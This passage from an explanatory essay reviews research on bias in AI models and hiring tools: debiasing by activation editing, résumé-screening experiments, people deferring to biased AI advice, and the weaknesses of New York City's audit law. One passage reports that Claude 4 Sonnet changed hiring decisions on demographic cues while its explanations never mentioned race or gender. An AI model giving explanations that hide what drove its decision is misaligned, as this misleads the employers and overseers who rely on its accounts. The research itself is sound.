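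Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training data predicted bias, whereas a model's architecture and size did not. Models trained on data that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to show more bias than those trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic "person" label. They suspected that this replacement helped reduce bias, but left the question for later work. If they are right, removing group information before training can reduce bias. That would fit the 2016 draft's advice to choose less prejudiced text better than it fits the draft's general objection to blindness.

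### From a pre-trained model to a task

Removing bias from a general-purpose model helps with decisions only if the change lasts until someone uses the model. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) on RoBERTa, a language model that developers adapt by fine-tuning, or training it further on examples of a task. One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model was 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" than one whose biography had used "she".

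Before fine-tuning, Steed's team subtracted a bias direction from the model's word representations, much as hard debiasing does. This reduced the model's tendency to pair certain pronouns with certain occupations, but the gap for surgeons remained. Even when they multiplied the subtraction by 50, the disparities across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated model. A version fine-tuned from random weights, with no earlier training, also showed a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.93), so the fine-tuning data must have been enough to produce most of it.

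These results support Caliskan's preference for checking fairness where a system is used. The disparities are still hard to fix, because balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed them either. Steed and colleagues advised developers to focus on the quality of their task data and on harms in context.

Many developers now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects bias in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. The models had to decide which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than female. Across occupations, these differences before prompting correlated at 0.94 or more with those afterwards, and none of the debiasing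 prompts they tried worked consistently.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, but the bias can still shrink. In the biggest Llama model, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues suggested that correcting the underlying model might keep bias out of later tasks, but acknowledged that their correlations could not establish a cause. Still, when there is no fine-tuning data to override what a model has learned, there is more reason to work on the model itself than Steed's experiments implied.

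### A model that represents race less

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the slogan "awareness is better than blindness" in its original sense, where the system itself keeps information about groups. In *Aligned but Blind*, they compared Llama 3 before and after alignment, the further training that adapts a model to human norms. They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

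In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment cut biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. On implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, alignment raised biased answers from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time.

To find out why, Sun's team examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the original model gave race and colour about equal weight. The team argues that alignment had trained the model to avoid racist answers, but that this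 training took effect only when the model represented the words as racial.

They then made the smaller aligned model represent race more strongly. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt clearly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. Those examples also included statements about unequal treatment at work, so they may have taught the model to avoid stereotypes as well as to recognise race. The activation experiment is less open to this problem, but its effect was smaller.

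Fine-tuning all the model's layers also increased the share of questions it failed to answer clearly in a follow-up test, from 0.7% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning only the early layers increased it to 3.7%.

Pairing "black" with "guilty" may not be racial if the model is treating "black" as a colour, but Sun and colleagues counted any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. They tested only one ambiguous pair of words in one family of models, and did not test decisions about people. Even so, their results fit the two-part design that Caliskan's team proposed in 2016. The unaligned model represented race and still gave biased answers, so awareness was not enough by itself. Awareness helped when the model had also learned how to act on it.

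### Editing activations in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) got the opposite result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by making race and gender less available to a model. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

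In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and interview rates in the open models the researchers tested differed by less than two percentage points between Black and white candidates. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. They consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the company's language about diversity. The explanations that some models gave for their decisions did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal differed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

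The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about each racial group and used the difference, after some rescaling, as a race direction. They found a gender direction in the same way. While the model was reading a résumé, they moved every activation v to a neutral point along each direction:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, every activation's value along u becomes 2. Hard debiasing would set that value to 0. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers.

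With this edit, the gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, so the method was not simply fitted to the résumés. It also worked when they removed the names and signalled race through membership of an alumni group instead. Some candidates belonged to groups from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others to groups from Georgetown or Emory.

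Deleting names from a résumé often leaves clues to the candidate's ethnicity in place. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.882 out of 1 at inferring ethnicity from anonymised résumés when they listed the candidate's languages, and 0.107 when they did not.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by between 0.10 and 3.71 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with Caliskan's 2021 statement that debiasing is "not a feasible solution", at least if one extends it from word embeddings to language models. The failure of the written instructions also counts against the hope that explicit rules could govern a system whose representations remain intact.

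But the result supports blindness less than it first appears to. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by its effect on decisions, and said they were neutralising the influence of race and gender without necessarily erasing the concepts. A developer can apply the edit while screening résumés and switch it off for a task that needs facts about gender. This satisfies the draft's requirement that remedies suit the application. MMLU, like the benchmarks of 2016, does not show whether the model retains such facts while the edit is on.

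Their findings may also be compatible with those of Sun's team. In the hiring task, two résumés differed only in what they suggested about race or gender, so suppressing that difference left the model little basis for treating them differently. In the word-pairing task, "black" kept its negative associations as a colour even when the model did not represent it as racial. Removing group information therefore helps when that information causes the unfair result, but can make the result worse when a safeguard depends on it.

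Alignment can also make models respond more strongly to a person's group. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after alignment, using profiles for 177 occupations that stated candidates' identities. They found that alignment increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The effects before alignment were small. Across all the aligned models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected than those without a disability. Inside one large model, alignment had shifted the representations of gender and race towards hiring, and that of disability slightly against it by the final layer. The disability results show that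 a model can represent a group clearly and still treat its members worse.

A model's answers can also look fair when there are differences inside the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three models' activations that separated statements by experts from statements by novices. They then asked the models professional questions, adding only a line about who was asking. Race and gender changed how expert the user appeared along this direction, though not in the same way in every model, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed.

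When Fuentes and Mueller pushed the activations of Llama-3-8B along this direction towards "novice", the share of candidates it would hire fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. But this deliberate intervention does not show that the differences they found between demographic groups are large enough to change a decision on their own.

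## Studies of hiring decisions, human reviewers and audits

Caliskan proposes securing fairness at the point of decision. That requires a test of whether a set of decisions is fair, and common tests can give conflicting results even when nobody disputes the facts.

### Two tests that conflict

An employer can select every qualified applicant and nobody else and still fail the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that the rule flags a process that recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified people in the first and 30 in the second. If the employer selects exactly those people, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6, which is below the 80%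 threshold.

The employer could instead select 40 people from each group. The ratio is 1, which passes, but at least ten qualified people in the first group are rejected and at least ten unqualified people in the second are selected. Selecting 44 and 36 also passes, with a ratio of 0.82 and at least six mistakes in each group. With ten more places, the employer could select 50 and 40, which just passes, without rejecting anyone qualified.

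The two tests conflict because the groups have different shares of qualified people. This illustrates Caliskan's 2021 warning that a system can meet one definition of fairness and still discriminate in another setting. The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. But its measure of merit may undervalue the second group, which might really have 50 qualified members. In that case, the ratio of 0.6 is a useful warning. Selection rates alone can't show whether the measure is accurate.

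### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by giving fictional candidates the same qualifications. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did so in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using three models built on Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Each model turns a whole document into a vector, so a program can rank résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description.

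They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and secondary school teachers. Before adding names, they confirmed that résumés scored higher for jobs in their own occupation than for others. They put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first names came from four sets of 20, one set each for names typical of Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

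For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it and tested whether the groups appeared equally often among them. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for every combination of three models and nine occupations.

| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
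| Men's names, women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men, White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are shares of tests, so the last row means that White men had a significant advantage in every test, not that the models never selected a Black man. Men's names did better overall, but women's names did better within each race. These results can all be correct because the tests count how often a gap was significant, not how large it was. But an auditor who looked only at gender would conclude that women needed protection and would miss that Black men fared worst.

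The race result depends heavily on how common the names are. In the main experiment, White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as Black men's names in a large body of text, a ratio chosen to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used names of roughly equal frequency, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White names may therefore be a preference for common names. Real Black applicants with rare names could still be at a disadvantage, but a developer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

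The models' preferences also did not match the make-up of the workforce. For example, they favoured women's names in some tests for engineering jobs, although women hold only 15.4% of those jobs. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male identities as a default instead of using learned information about occupations. If so, Caliskan's older argument that bias carries useful information is weak here, because the preferences do not track the facts that WEFAT measures.

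Wilson and Caliskan doubted that deleting names would be enough, because proxies such as word choice would remain. They criticised two other remedies, debiasing embeddings and reranking the selected documents, for assuming that the ideal relationship between groups is "one of sameness rather than difference". Reranking changes the decision, not the representation, so this objection applies to one form of decision-level fairness as well as to blindness.

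Findings about bias in one model do not carry over to every other model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some chatbots scored named candidates lower while others scored them higher. Karvonen and Marks tested a different set of models and found a bias towards Black and female candidates. An employer therefore can't infer the direction of its own system's bias from a published study and has to test the system it uses.

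### People who follow biased advice

Many employers expect a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Caliskan had recommended this safeguard since 2016 and later helped to test it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring choices by 528 people recruited online in the United States.

Participants read a job description and five short résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Each remaining trial therefore had two chosen candidates from one group and one from the other.

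All participants first chose candidates without AI advice. They then saw one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased set of simulated AI recommendations, in random order. For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which the three models from the 2024 study favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. In the severe conditions, the AI recommended candidates from only one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

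| AI advice | AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that people chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Without AI, people favoured neither group. With moderately biased advice, their choices almost exactly matched the AI's, and they followed even severely biased advice about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, they followed it about 85% of the time.

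The participants had little reason to object to any single recommendation, because the main candidates were equally good and every shortlist had to favour one group. The bias became visible only across hundreds of choices. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time would also struggle to see it, whereas an auditor can count outcomes over a year. The experiment did not test how often people would accept a biased recommendation of a clearly weaker candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one. Professional recruiters with more time might also do better than the participants.

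### Whether awareness helped

When the 2024 study came out, Caliskan told the University of Washington (2024) that "the public needs to understand that these systems are biased". The 2025 experiment only modestly supports such awareness as a remedy. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that how much people had heard about AI in hiring did not help predict their choices. People who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to some extent.

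Recognising a particular bias may help more. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 49.3 points for severe bias in the opposite direction. Wilson and colleagues concluded that training should cover unfamiliar biases as well as familiar ones. For example, people who expect AI to favour White men would be poorly prepared for the models Karvonen and Marks tested.

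The researchers also asked some participants to take an Implicit Association Test on race and social status before choosing candidates, and others to take it afterwards. Taking it first increased the preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs by 13.0%, and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% drop in the preference for them for low-status jobs. This drop runs against a stereotype, but it does not help Asian applicants who want those jobs.

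This evidence is weaker than the 13% in the paper's abstract makes it appear. The overall interaction between the order of the tasks and the status of the job was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the follow-up comparisons was. The researchers also did not report a significant change in how closely people followed the AI, so they did not establish their conclusion that the test can make people more resilient to biased recommendations. People's test scores did not predict their choices. If taking the test had an effect, it may have done so by reminding people of stereotypes in general, and the researchers suggest that other reminders might work too.

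Wilson and colleagues still want people involved, because people can take responsibility and adapt to circumstances. But if reviewers largely copy a system's recommendations, the bias in those recommendations has to be reduced before reviewers see them. A developer could do that by applying a rule to the system's outputs or by changing the model, as Karvonen and Marks did when they edited activations. Human review is therefore less independent of the model than Caliskan's division between perception and action implied.

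### New York City's audit law

Caliskan has also long recommended independent audits, which New York City now requires by law. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began applying it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the main duties listed in Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

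Few employers have published audit results. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found public results from only five companies in September 2023, two months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, since it largely leaves that decision to employers. The title *Null Compliance* refers to the fact that when an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it.

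In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had handled complaints badly and reviewed companies inaccurately. Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

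The law remains in force, with the same duties and penalties. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and they expect more structured enforcement. Better enforcement would address the agency's failure to spot violations, but it would not by itself stop employers from deciding that they are exempt.

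### What an audit can miss

Even an employer that complies has considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some historical data, for example from particular periods, if it discloses doing so.

The result of an audit can depend on how the auditor groups the data. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for finance jobs. Across both job types, it recommends 40% of each group and passes the audit. But it recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at half the rate of White applicants, and White applicants for warehouse jobs at about two-thirds the rate of Black applicants.

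*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a Stanford-led study, followed 4 million applications to more than 1,700 positions at about 150 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants through games. It found adverse impact against Black applicants under the four-fifths rule in 10.62% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates. The vendor's own analysis had pooled applicants across employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to raise legal concerns (Fortune, 2026).

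The disparities appeared even though the games did not openly include demographic information and the vendor tried to debias every model. Stanford HAI describes the affected applicants as facing discrimination, but a four-fifths test cannot establish that. A low ratio may come from the tool or from differences between the applicants, as the example of 50 and 30 qualified applicants shows. An auditor can still use the ratio to decide which positions to investigate.

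The team also found that some applicants were rejected repeatedly, a pattern that an audit of a single employer would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions screened by this vendor, 10% were rejected from all four. The average position recommended 58.2% of its applicants, so four independent decisions at that rate would reject only about 3% of people every time (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the team's own analysis also found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce.

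Local Law 144 audits measure disparities by race and gender, so they can miss unequal treatment on other grounds. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI systems that score speech in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script, so the content of the answers can't explain the gap. The researchers could detect the gap from the scores without knowing how the models represent accents, which is a practical advantage of auditing outputs.

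### Caliskan's latest proposals for hiring tools

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) described some of these weaknesses in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a policy report for Brookings. They criticised New York's law for exempting some firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers and letting those firms judge whether they qualify for the exemption. They argued that such systems need the same scrutiny as fully automated ones because people may simply defer to the AI. The experiment with 528 participants, published later that year, strengthened their case.

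They called for regular audits with public results, clear standards for compliance, and more access for independent auditors to proprietary systems. They also wanted audits and discrimination law to cover combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender, citing a 2024 California law that recognises them. They said job applicants should know when an employer uses AI, consent to it and be able to appeal. They pointed to US credit-reporting law as a model for appeals, since it lets people dispute errors in reports used to deny them a job.

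An appeal can correct a false statement about someone's qualifications, but it is less suited to correcting the bias in these experiments. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot know how the system would have ranked the same résumé under another name. Applicants would need audit results for the particular job to support a suspicion of bias.

Wilson and Caliskan's report is less absolute about debiasing than Caliskan's 2021 paper. They called it "infeasible" to remove all identifying information from training data or résumés, and said that trying could make a system perform worse, though they gave no measurements of this. But they asked researchers, companies and policymakers to work towards "greater debiasing tools", and offered their policy proposals as steps to take in the meantime.
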